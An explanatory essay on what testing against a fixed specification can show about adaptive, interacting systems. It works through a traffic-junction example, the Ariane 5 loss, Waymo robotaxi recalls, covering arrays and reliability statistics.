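# What testing against a fixed specification can and cannot show about systems that adapt and interact

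## What does a test against a specification establish?

Engineers often test a system by running it on chosen inputs, comparing the outputs with a written specification, and inferring from the results how the system will behave in use. The practice developed with conventional software, whose behaviour programmers fix in advance. Engineers now also apply it to automated vehicles, game-playing programs and AI agents built on language models. Some of these systems change with experience, and many work among people and machines that react to them. How far the inference applies to such systems depends on what justifies it in the simplest case, where the system never changes and the description of its surroundings is correct.

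Felderer and Ramler distinguish two senses of "testing" in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (2021). Software engineers mean running a system to reveal defects, and they treat any wrong output as something to fix. Machine-learning researchers usually mean measuring a trained model's accuracy on data held back from its training. A model that gets about one run in a hundred wrong may still be acceptable. The software engineers' sense is older and has a more exact vocabulary.

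### The parts of a test

An automated vehicle is approaching a junction with traffic lights. One small part of its software, the junction rule, receives the signal's state, the distance to the stop line and whether there is cross traffic. It returns one of three commands: proceed, slow or stop.

The *system under test* is the exact system and configuration whose behaviour a test observes. Here it is one version of the junction rule on one type of computer. The *specification* is the written statement of what the system must do for each kind of input. A test case pairs an *input* (red light, 40 metres, no cross traffic) with an *expected output* (stop). The *oracle* is whatever determines whether the observed output is correct. For the junction rule, the oracle compares the output with the expected command, and the test passes if they match.

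*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines inputs and outputs broadly. A stimulus is anything that can change the system's observable behaviour, including configuration settings and the contents of a database. A response is anything a tester can observe, including how long the system took, so a "stop" that arrives two seconds late can fail the test. The paper also makes explicit that p(i), the familiar notation for the output of program p on input i, is shorthand for returning p to its start state and then supplying i. Without that reset, the result might depend on whatever the tester ran before.

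### Choosing the inputs

Here is an invented specification for the junction rule, for a vehicle approaching at 36 kilometres an hour.

| Signal | Cross traffic | Far (over 60 m, up to 120 m) | Middle (25 m to 60 m) | Near (under 25 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | No | Slow | Stop | Stop |
| Red | Yes | Slow | Stop | Stop |
| Amber | No | Slow | Stop | Proceed |
| Amber | Yes | Slow | Stop | Stop |
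| Green | No | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| Green | Yes | Slow | Slow | Stop |
| Dark | No | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Dark | Yes | Slow | Stop | Stop |

If the vehicle measures distance in steps of 0.1 metres, the rule can receive 1,201 distances in each of the eight rows, or 9,608 different inputs. A computer could run them all, but real systems accept far too many inputs for that, so testers choose which ones to run. The standard method is *equivalence partitioning*, in which testers divide the inputs into classes whose members the system should treat alike and test one member of each. Four signal states, three distance bands and two traffic conditions give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 classes, one for each command in the table. A tester might pick 90, 42 and 12 metres to represent the three bands and run each distance in all eight rows.

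Letting one member stand for the rest takes a hypothesis about the program. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) gives the version that engineers use for cars and other embedded systems, under the name of the uniformity hypothesis: the result of a test does not depend on which value the tester takes from the range. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) puts it formally. For a class U,

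for every test t in U: if the system passes t, then the system passes every test in U.

The specification doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a programmer wrote a separate branch of code for distances from 25 up to 40 metres and made a mistake in it. The table has no boundary at 40 metres, so a tester working from it has no reason to test on both sides of that distance. The test at 42 metres would pass, even though the program gives the wrong command at 150 of the 351 distances in the middle band.

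*Boundary-value analysis* addresses one common way the hypothesis fails. Programmers easily write "more than 25" when they should write "25 or more", so testers add inputs on each side of every boundary. *WebMAC* (2026), which presents a tool for testing web systems, describes combining partitions with boundary values as common practice when testing resources are limited. For the junction rule, testing each of the eight rows at 0, 24.9, 25.0, 60.0, 60.1 and 120 metres takes 48 tests. If the code wrongly puts 25.0 metres in the near band, only two rows expose the error. With amber and no cross traffic, "stop" becomes "proceed", and with green and cross traffic, "slow" becomes "stop". In the other six rows, the command is the same on both sides of the boundary, so the output is correct despite the error.

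Suppose the original 24 tests pass. The tester has observed that one version of the rule, in one configuration, gave the specified command on 24 of 9,608 inputs, or 0.25 per cent. Coverage, the share of a listed set of items that the tests exercise, is 100 per cent if the items are classes. Only the uniformity hypothesis supports the inference from 24 correct outputs to 9,608.

Early evidence for partitioning inputs into classes was discouraging. *STADS* (2018), which models testing on the way biologists estimate undiscovered species, describes an experiment by Duran and Ntafos in which sampling every class did only slightly better than picking inputs at random. A possible reason is that a single test in a class is certain to find a fault only if the fault spoils the entire class. If the fault spoils a share θ of the class, one randomly placed test finds it with probability θ, which in the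 junction rule is about 43 per cent for the bad branch below 40 metres and 0.3 per cent for the misplaced boundary. Later work was more favourable. *PSALM* (2025) reports a proof that partitioning detects faults at least as well as random selection, however the classes are drawn, provided that the number of tests in each class is proportional to its size. One test per class does not meet that condition in the junction rule, where a far class holds 600 inputs and a near class 250.

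So partitions are most useful when the tester has good reason to think they match how the program works. For example, *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (2026), a study of car firmware under the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, applies them only to functions of pure logic, with explicit inputs, observable outputs and no dependence on timing or other devices. The junction rule fits that description, but the vehicle as a whole does not.

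### From the rule to the road

The 24 passes concern a table of commands. People want the vehicle to cross without hitting anyone, but the table contains nothing about collisions.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the relation between the two in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave sums up its view of requirements by writing that the environment is not just the most important thing but the only thing. A *requirement*, R, is a condition that people want to hold in the world. The specification, S, covers only what happens where the machine meets the world: what it senses and what it does in response. Between them stand the *environment assumptions*, W, statements about the world outside the system that must be true for the specification to deliver what people want. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of definitions taken from the paper,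 marks the difference by grammatical mood. Assumptions are in the indicative, since they describe the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. Requirements and specifications are in the optative, the mood of wishes. The three fit together when

W, S ⊨ R

or in words: whenever the assumptions are true and the system meets its specification, the requirement holds. (Other writers use D or K for the assumptions.)

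Lectures by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), *A reference model for requirements engineering*, apply the scheme to a traffic light. The specification is that the lights never show green in crossing directions at the same time, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The specification entails the requirement only with the added assumptions that drivers obey the signals and that their cars work.

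For the automated vehicle, the traffic light now belongs to W. Let R be that the vehicle does not collide with crossing traffic, and let S be the table. W must then include at least the assumptions that the signal state the rule receives matches the lamp, that the cross-traffic input is "yes" whenever somebody is crossing or about to cross, that the brakes can stop the vehicle in the distance available, and that drivers facing a red light stay where they are. Without the last assumption, the argument fails, because the light can be green, the road clear, and the rule correct to return "proceed", and a driver can still run the red light and hit the side of the vehicle.

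Testing a machine against S gives no evidence about W. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as holding enough information for the implementer to build the machine without further knowledge of the environment. A tester can therefore check the machine without looking at the environment either. When the tester types in "no cross traffic", the test does not check whether the sensors on a real road would report "no" only when the road is clear.

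Engineers distinguish *verification*, which compares a solution with the problem as stated, from *validation*, which compares the stated problem with the world. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides each into two checks. Verification checks whether the program running on its computer satisfies the specification, and whether the specification satisfies the requirements if the assumptions hold. Validation checks whether the developers found and understood all the relevant requirements, and all the relevant facts about the environment. The 24 tests address only the first of these four checks, whether the program satisfies its specification, and they cover only a sample of cases.

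The other three can go wrong while every test passes. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, describes an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot sense what the driver wants, so its specification requires it to set the brake control to "off" when the engine-speed sensor reads "up". To conclude that this satisfies the requirement, one must assume that drivers who want to start press the accelerator, that the engine speeds up if and only if somebody presses it, and that the sensor and the brake work. On a hot day, the air conditioning starts and raises the engine speed, so the brake releases with nobody's foot on the pedal. A tester who supplied "up" and saw "off" would still have been right to record a pass. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the scheme to machine learning and also traces failures there to assumptions that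 developers left vague, were false, or stopped being true.

### When nobody has the right answer

The junction rule comes with a correct command for every input, which most systems lack. The difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect is called the *oracle problem*. Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function, which returns true or false for some behaviours and nothing for others. They compare it with an ideal "ground truth" that always gives the right answer but that nobody can know except in trivial cases. In general, no oracle is both *sound*, meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and *complete*, meaning that it accepts everything that is correct.

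The hardest case is a program written to find an unknown answer, such as one that computes more digits of pi than anyone has computed before. The tester cannot look up the expected output. One remedy, which Barr and colleagues credit to Davis and Weyuker, is a *pseudo-oracle*, a second program that another team writes independently, perhaps in another language, to run on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but matching outputs are weaker evidence because both teams may have started from the same mistaken formula.

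Ordinary projects have a milder form of this problem. Most industrial testers have no formal specification, so they judge outputs by hand, and written specifications quickly go out of date. Kaner concludes in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that oracles are heuristics, useful in general but sometimes misleading. A failed test therefore shows that the system and the oracle disagree, but not which one is wrong. Suppose the junction rule returns "stop" for a dark signal at 12 metres with no cross traffic. The test fails because the table lists "slow" for that case, but the table is wrong wherever the law treats a dark signal as a stop sign.

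### What the inference rests on

Specification testing is still useful. With a trustworthy oracle, a single failure refutes the claim that the program meets its specification and gives the developer an input that reproduces the fault. A test also runs the actual code on an actual computer, so it can catch mistakes that a design review would miss. Checking a program against a precise enough specification is objective work, and Easterbrook notes that it could in principle be automated. Automation matters because software changes constantly. Developers rerun the old tests after each change to see whether it broke anything (*regression testing*), and Felderer and Ramler describe automated tests as the way quality assurance keeps pace with frequent releases, though the tests cost money to maintain. Writing tests also helps before any of them run, because somebody has to decide what the vehicle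 should do at a dark signal in order to fill in the expected output.

To go further, from a set of passes to acceptable behaviour on the road, one needs five conditions.

1. The environment assumptions are true where the vehicle drives, and not merely where its developers live.
2. The input classes are meaningful. The program treats the members of a class alike, and every situation that matters belongs to some class. A flashing amber light belongs to none of the 24.
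3. The system in use is the one that the tester examined, in the same version and configuration. If it carries anything over from one junction to the next, its response to the same input may differ from the response after a reset.
4. The surroundings do not respond to the system. In the test, cross traffic is a fixed "yes" or "no". On the road, a waiting driver may see the vehicle slow down, take that as an invitation and pull out, so that the command "slow" itself turns a "no" into a "yes".
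5. There is a usable oracle: somebody, or something, can tell a correct output from an incorrect one for the inputs that occur.

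## What happens when the world departs from the specification?

A false assumption about the operating environment destroyed a European rocket in 1996. The case is well documented because an official inquiry recovered the failed equipment and reconstructed the events almost to the millisecond.

### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4.

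The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The main computer used these measurements to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two such units with identical hardware and software, so the main computer could switch to the second if the first failed.

One function in the reused software aligned the unit before launch, on the assumption that the rocket was standing still. After lift-off its results were meaningless, but it kept running for about 40 seconds. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it anyway. The Board presumed that people thought it unwise to change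 software that worked well.

The failure then went as follows.

1. Early in its flight, Ariane 5 had a considerably higher horizontal speed than Ariane 4. The alignment function calculated a quantity related to that speed, the horizontal bias, which rose much higher than anyone had expected.
2. The program tried to convert the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
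3. The code had no protection against an error at that point, so the specification's general rule for errors applied. The unit reported a failure, stored a record of it and shut down its processor.
4. The main computer could not switch to the backup unit. That unit had run the same program on the same motion, and it had shut down for the same reason one data cycle earlier, a cycle being 72 milliseconds.
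5. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. It swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air separated the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error beforehand and found seven variables that might overflow in a conversion. They protected four but not the other three, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent and partly because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal bias. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements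 and specification.

In the notation W, S ⊨ R, W lacked the assumption that the horizontal bias would fit into 16 bits for the first 40 seconds of flight. This assumption held for Ariane 4's flight path but not for Ariane 5's, although the code had not changed. The unit met S throughout. The specification required even the shutdown, and the Board notes that the supplier was only following it.

The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental factors, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but nobody tested it under Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The Board's main explanation is that the specification did not contain the trajectory. Engineers could have run this test on the ground by feeding the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

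The project had a second opportunity to find the fault when it ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, in which the simulated rocket responded to the commands of real equipment. For the inertial units, however, engineers substituted software models. A model of what the unit should do would include the 16-bit conversion only if someone thought to add it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board records that the project had first planned to include the real units and reversed the decision in 1992. The Board accepted the reasons as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated such critical equipment.

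### Declaring where a system works

The Board also criticised the specification for not stating the limits of the chosen design. It wanted a statement of such limits to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. Developers of automated vehicles declare the conditions in which a system is designed to work, which are called its *operational design domain*. These typically cover places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The vehicle at the junction might have a domain of mapped city streets with speed limits up to 50 kilometres an hour, by day or night, without snow or standing water.

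A domain reduces what W has to cover. If the vehicle never drives on ice, nobody needs to show that its brakes work on ice. However, somebody or something has to notice when conditions leave the domain, and the vehicle then needs a safe way to stop. But developers describe the domain one attribute at a time, so a situation can match every attribute and still be one that nobody considered. For example, a dry city street at noon is inside the example domain even if a police officer is standing in the middle of it.

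ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, or when people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. The functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 divides situations into four areas, according to whether developers know of them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous.

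| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a red light, for which the junction rule returns "stop" | Area 2: a flashing amber light, once somebody notices that the table omits it |
| Unknown | Area 4: a situation nobody thought of, which the vehicle happens to handle | Area 3: a situation nobody thought of, which the vehicle gets wrong |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. A situation moves from area 3 to area 2 when a test, routine monitoring or a crash reveals it. The vehicle is as dangerous as before, but its developers can now move the situation to area 1 by changing the vehicle's behaviour, or change the domain so that the vehicle no longer meets it. Safe situations can also become unsafe. New software can mishandle a situation that the old software handled correctly, and a change in the surroundings can make an unchanged response unsafe, as Ariane 5's trajectory did.

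### Robotaxis in unexpected traffic

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has reported a series of safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. These reports are called recalls, although Waymo owns the cars and usually fixes them with software updates. The filings describe what the cars did but leave the field for the cause blank, so readers often have to infer which assumption failed. The filings also record only failures. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the company's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

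On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, with the pickup sticking out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, that the pickup's rearmost axle was turned, so it never swung into line behind the truck, and the software may have predicted its motion wrongly. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls the misalignment a "persistent orientation mismatch". The software apparently relied on towed vehicles staying in line behind the vehicle towing them.

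Tow trucks, backward-facing pickups and vehicles that straddle two lanes are all familiar. Only the combination was new. It may be exceptionally rare across all of Waymo's driving, as the company told NHTSA, but once one car had met the pickup, another Waymo car on the same street was quite likely to meet it too, and both cars ran the same software. Ariane 5's backup unit offered no protection for the same reason.

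In another case, the order of events was unfamiliar. On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a minor site, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car followed an officer's directions and that something then temporarily obstructed the officer.

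Hand signals and blocked views are both common. The car behaved as if an order expired when the person who gave it went out of sight. The junction rule would make the same mistake if a tester added an input for police signals, because it responds only to its current inputs. If the tester resets it before each test, as the p(i) notation requires, it returns "stop" when an officer signals "stop" and "proceed" when there is no officer and the road is clear. Both tests pass, and only a test that runs the two situations in sequence shows the error. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall on 19 November, for what appears to be its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

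Sometimes the car recognised the hazard and responded badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported from San Antonio that the flood swept the car away. That response makes sense only if slowing down is enough to get a car through. The filing confines the defect to floods on fast roads, a combination of two familiar conditions.

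Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, it narrowed the operational design domain as a first remedy while it developed a final one. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. A car that met deep water anywhere else would presumably still have slowed down and carried on.

### Rules that conflict

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars also had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As Waymo describes it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software classified some cars that were stopping for a school bus as impeding it or another priority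 vehicle. Those cars then drove past the bus to get out of the way. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

School buses had not changed, but a new combination within the software made a familiar situation unsafe. The feature for priority vehicles relied on another part of the program to signal when a bus needed room, and that part had become unreliable for a bus that was letting children off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions. It sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

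Whether the correction worked is in dispute. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator, refers to 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented by late November 2025. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. In November 2026, NHTSA announced a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

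The later incidents may have a different cause from the earlier ones. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a weak source because it is a news aggregator's summary, describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. If that is correct, the failed assumption was about the remote worker, and better predictions about the bus would not have helped.

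Waymo's problem with closed freeway lanes also recurred after a remedy. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May events to cars that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, the rule about hazards had overridden the rule about cones, though both were sensible. Waymo updated the software in June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

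According to Rivers, eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The company stopped freeway driving across the country and filed a second recall without a final remedy ready. It reported no collisions or injuries.

The cars seem to have treated a lane that was physically open as one they were allowed to use. This situation was already known by the autumn, since it had led to a recall. A less familiar one arose when a car tried to pass a rolling roadblock. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while someone clears the road ahead. Slow police cars and gaps in traffic are both ordinary, but here the combination meant that nobody should overtake. Hogan admits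 that the manoeuvre confused him too the first time he saw it, although he slowed down and stayed behind.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped where they were with hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, while other drivers swerved around them.

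Waymo had already designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car first requested a check to confirm its decision. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. This time the requests spiked and formed a backlog, so cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

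A queue like this can form abruptly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 remote workers take 30 seconds to answer each request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, cars send four requests a minute and hardly wait, and even at 30 a minute the delays would be short. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request will take five minutes to reach a worker. Each request is a sensible precaution for the car that sends it, but it lengthens the wait for the requests behind it.

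The assumption that help would arrive quickly failed because it depended on only a few cars needing help at once. That is reasonable when signals break down one at a time, but a power cut makes them fail together. Dark signals, remote checks and heavy traffic were all familiar, but the number of cars meeting them at the same moment was new.

No number of tests with one car at one dark signal would have revealed the problem. The junction rule has rows for dark signals, and it would pass all its tests on them. A tester could have found the backlog only by treating the fleet and its remote staff as the system under test and sending them thousands of dark signals at once. The 7,000 crossings are hard to interpret as a test result because Waymo did not publish how many requests there were or how many cars got stuck. HeadTopics reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand and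 that an emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes.

Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It later began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. In California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, asked, "What if this had been an earthquake?" An earthquake might also damage roads and the communication links that remote help depends on, and information about power cuts would not solve either problem.

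### Would a longer specification have been enough?

There is a good deal of truth in the objection that these are all ordinary bugs, which can be fixed by adding the missing rule and testing for it. Most of the missing rules fit into a sentence, such as "do not drive into water that may be too deep" or "stay stopped until the officer waves you on". Waymo began installing its correction for the towed pickup nine days after the collisions. The Ariane 5 inquiry found that one feasible ground test would have exposed the overflow. Calling these failures unforeseeable would excuse too much, especially for the flood, where the car had already detected the danger.

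The rules are easy to write now because the accidents have shown what they should be. Before the accidents, the author of a specification would have had to foresee that cross traffic might hide an officer, among all the other things that might become hidden at a junction. Adding rules also creates new ways to fail. The software with the school-bus defect already had a rule to stop for the bus, but another rule overrode it. If any two rules can conflict, 20 rules give 190 pairs to check and 40 rules give 780. Checking every pair once would not have found this conflict, because it appeared only after Waymo changed the predictions that one of the rules used.

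The repeated failures are also evidence against the objection, though not conclusive. By late June 2026, Waymo had identified the problem of closed freeway lanes and installed software to correct it, but its cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. The correction may have been incomplete, and the fleet was growing, which gave the same defect more chances to cause failures. NHTSA has yet to establish why the school bus incidents continued.

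The power cut is the hardest case for the sceptic, because no extra rule about how one car should cross a dark junction would have exposed the queue. A specification for the whole service could have set a maximum waiting time for when a thousand signals were out, and engineers could have tested it with simulated requests. But somebody would first have had to realise that the electricity supply, the cars' caution and the number of remote workers all affected one another. People told to write a longer specification still have to work out which assumptions to add, and the Ariane 5 partners agreed to leave the trajectory out of theirs even after considering it.

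## Could more tests close the gap?

In most of these failures, familiar things came together in an unfamiliar way. One remedy is to test more combinations, and another is to run the system until it has gone long enough without failing to be trusted. Both help, but to very different degrees. Covering the combinations takes far less work than one would expect from their number, whereas demonstrating a very low failure rate can take longer than anyone can wait.

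### Covering combinations

Suppose engineers describe a road junction by ten factors, such as the traffic signal, the weather, the lighting and what the nearest pedestrian is doing, and allow four values for each. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one test a minute, running them all would take about two years.

If a fault needs only two of the factors to have particular values, a much smaller set of tests will find it. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. Every test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 of these combinations. Sixteen tests would be enough if they never repeated a combination. Some repetition is unavoidable, but a few dozen tests can cover all 720.

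The trick is easier to see with three factors that have two values each. They have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair.

| Test | Weather | Light | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | No |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Yes |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Yes |
| 4 | Rain | Night | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values, so if the vehicle always fails in rain at night, test 4 will show it. But if it fails only when rain, darkness and a cyclist coincide, the vehicle will pass all four tests.

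Engineers call such a table a *covering array*. In the notation of IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, CA(N; t, k, v) is a table with N rows (the tests) and k columns (the factors). Each entry is one of v values, and any t columns contain all vᵗ combinations at least once. The table above is CA(4; 2, 3, 2). Finding the smallest array is so hard in general that practical tools produce one that is nearly the smallest.

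Raising t catches faults that need more factors, at a price. For ten factors with four values each:

| Factors that act together (t) | Combinations to cover | Lower limit on tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that a real array may need two or three times the lower limit. On that estimate, covering every combination of four factors would take 500 to 800 tests, and covering every combination of six would take 8,000 to 12,000, still only about one per cent of the full set.

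### How many factors does a failure need?

Whether t = 4 or t = 6 is enough depends on how real software fails. Kuhn and his co-authors analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for handling scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. For each system where researchers had counted the conditions that triggered a failure, the maximum was between four and six.

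Most of the failures studied involved only one or two conditions. In 109 recalls of medical devices, tests of all pairs of conditions could have detected 97 per cent of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw involved four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions accounted for more than 70 per cent of the documented failures. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that about 40 per cent of the web server's failures came from a single value, such as an overlong file name, and another 30 per cent from a combination of two. Three or fewer values accounted for almost 90 per cent.

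The result was weaker for NASA's Remote Agent, the software most like an autonomous vehicle's. Remote Agent planned operations for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. According to Kuhn and colleagues, testing all pairs found over 80 per cent of the bugs that produced wrong plans or prevented the program from finding one, but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces.

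The US standards agency NIST calls the general pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", but notes that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The counts may also be too low. The medical study discarded 233 of its 342 recalls because the reports didn't contain enough information to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions will be rare and hard to reproduce, so the limit of six describes failures that people noticed and understood.

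A larger difficulty is that somebody has to name the factors. Kuhn and colleagues classify the Ariane 5 disaster as a failure triggered by one condition, a higher horizontal speed than Ariane 4's. Even the weakest covering array would have exposed it if it had included a column for horizontal speed with a value high enough to cause the overflow. But the project had left the trajectory out of the specification. Likewise, an array for the robotaxi that hit the towed pickup would have needed a column for the angle between a towed vehicle and its tow truck.

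Order and timing also multiply the number of cases to test. The robotaxi that moved off when traffic hid a police officer went wrong because of what had happened a moment earlier. If the situation at one junction can affect behaviour at the next, there are 1,048,576², or about 1.1 trillion, ordered pairs of situations. Ten events that each happen once can occur in 3,628,800 orders, and varying the gaps between them adds more cases. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

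Covering arrays can reduce the number of tests needed. Two junctions with ten factors each give twenty factors, and a few dozen tests can still cover every pair. The tester must then decide how many earlier junctions to include, which is easy if the system retains nothing after each junction and hard if it retains months of experience.

### Situations nobody listed

No covering array has a column for a factor that nobody thought of. It is still possible to estimate how often such surprises will occur, with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to his wartime colleague Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* belongs to the same family of methods as biologists' estimates of undiscovered species:

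probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations).

Suppose a vehicle logs 20 unusual encounters at junctions: eight with roadworks, five with dark signals, four with badly parked lorries, and one each with a loose dog, a funeral procession and a fallen branch. Three kinds appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is 3/20, or 15 per cent. If we remove each encounter from the log in turn, the other 19 include one of the same kind except when we remove the dog, the procession or the branch. Three of the 20 would therefore have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19, and the formula is based on the assumption that the next encounter will be new about as often.

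The estimate assumes that past and future encounters are independent draws from the same mix of situations. A log from Phoenix in summer is a poor guide to the chance of surprises in a snowy city. Clustered encounters also make the estimate misleading. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the San Francisco power cut, and a log of that day would make dark signals look familiar even though nearly all the crossings came from a single event. The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides situations into kinds, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the next surprise will be.

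### From passes to a failure rate

A tester can also set combinations aside and ask how often the system fails. Suppose it fails on each run with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a long series of passes very unlikely, so the tester rules out every p that would give the observed record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest p that remains satisfies

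(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes every one of n tests, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in no more than about 3/n of runs. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 passes and no failures, the limit is about one failure in 100 runs. Lowering it to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 passes. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same limit takes about 4,600 passes.

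If the tester had drawn the junction rule's 24 inputs at random from those that the vehicle meets on the road, 24 passes would support only the claim that the rule fails on no more than about 12 per cent of such inputs. The tester instead picked representatives of each class, so the formula doesn't apply. A covering array has the same drawback. Its many odd combinations make it good at finding faults, but they also mean that its pass rate is not an estimate of reliability in use.

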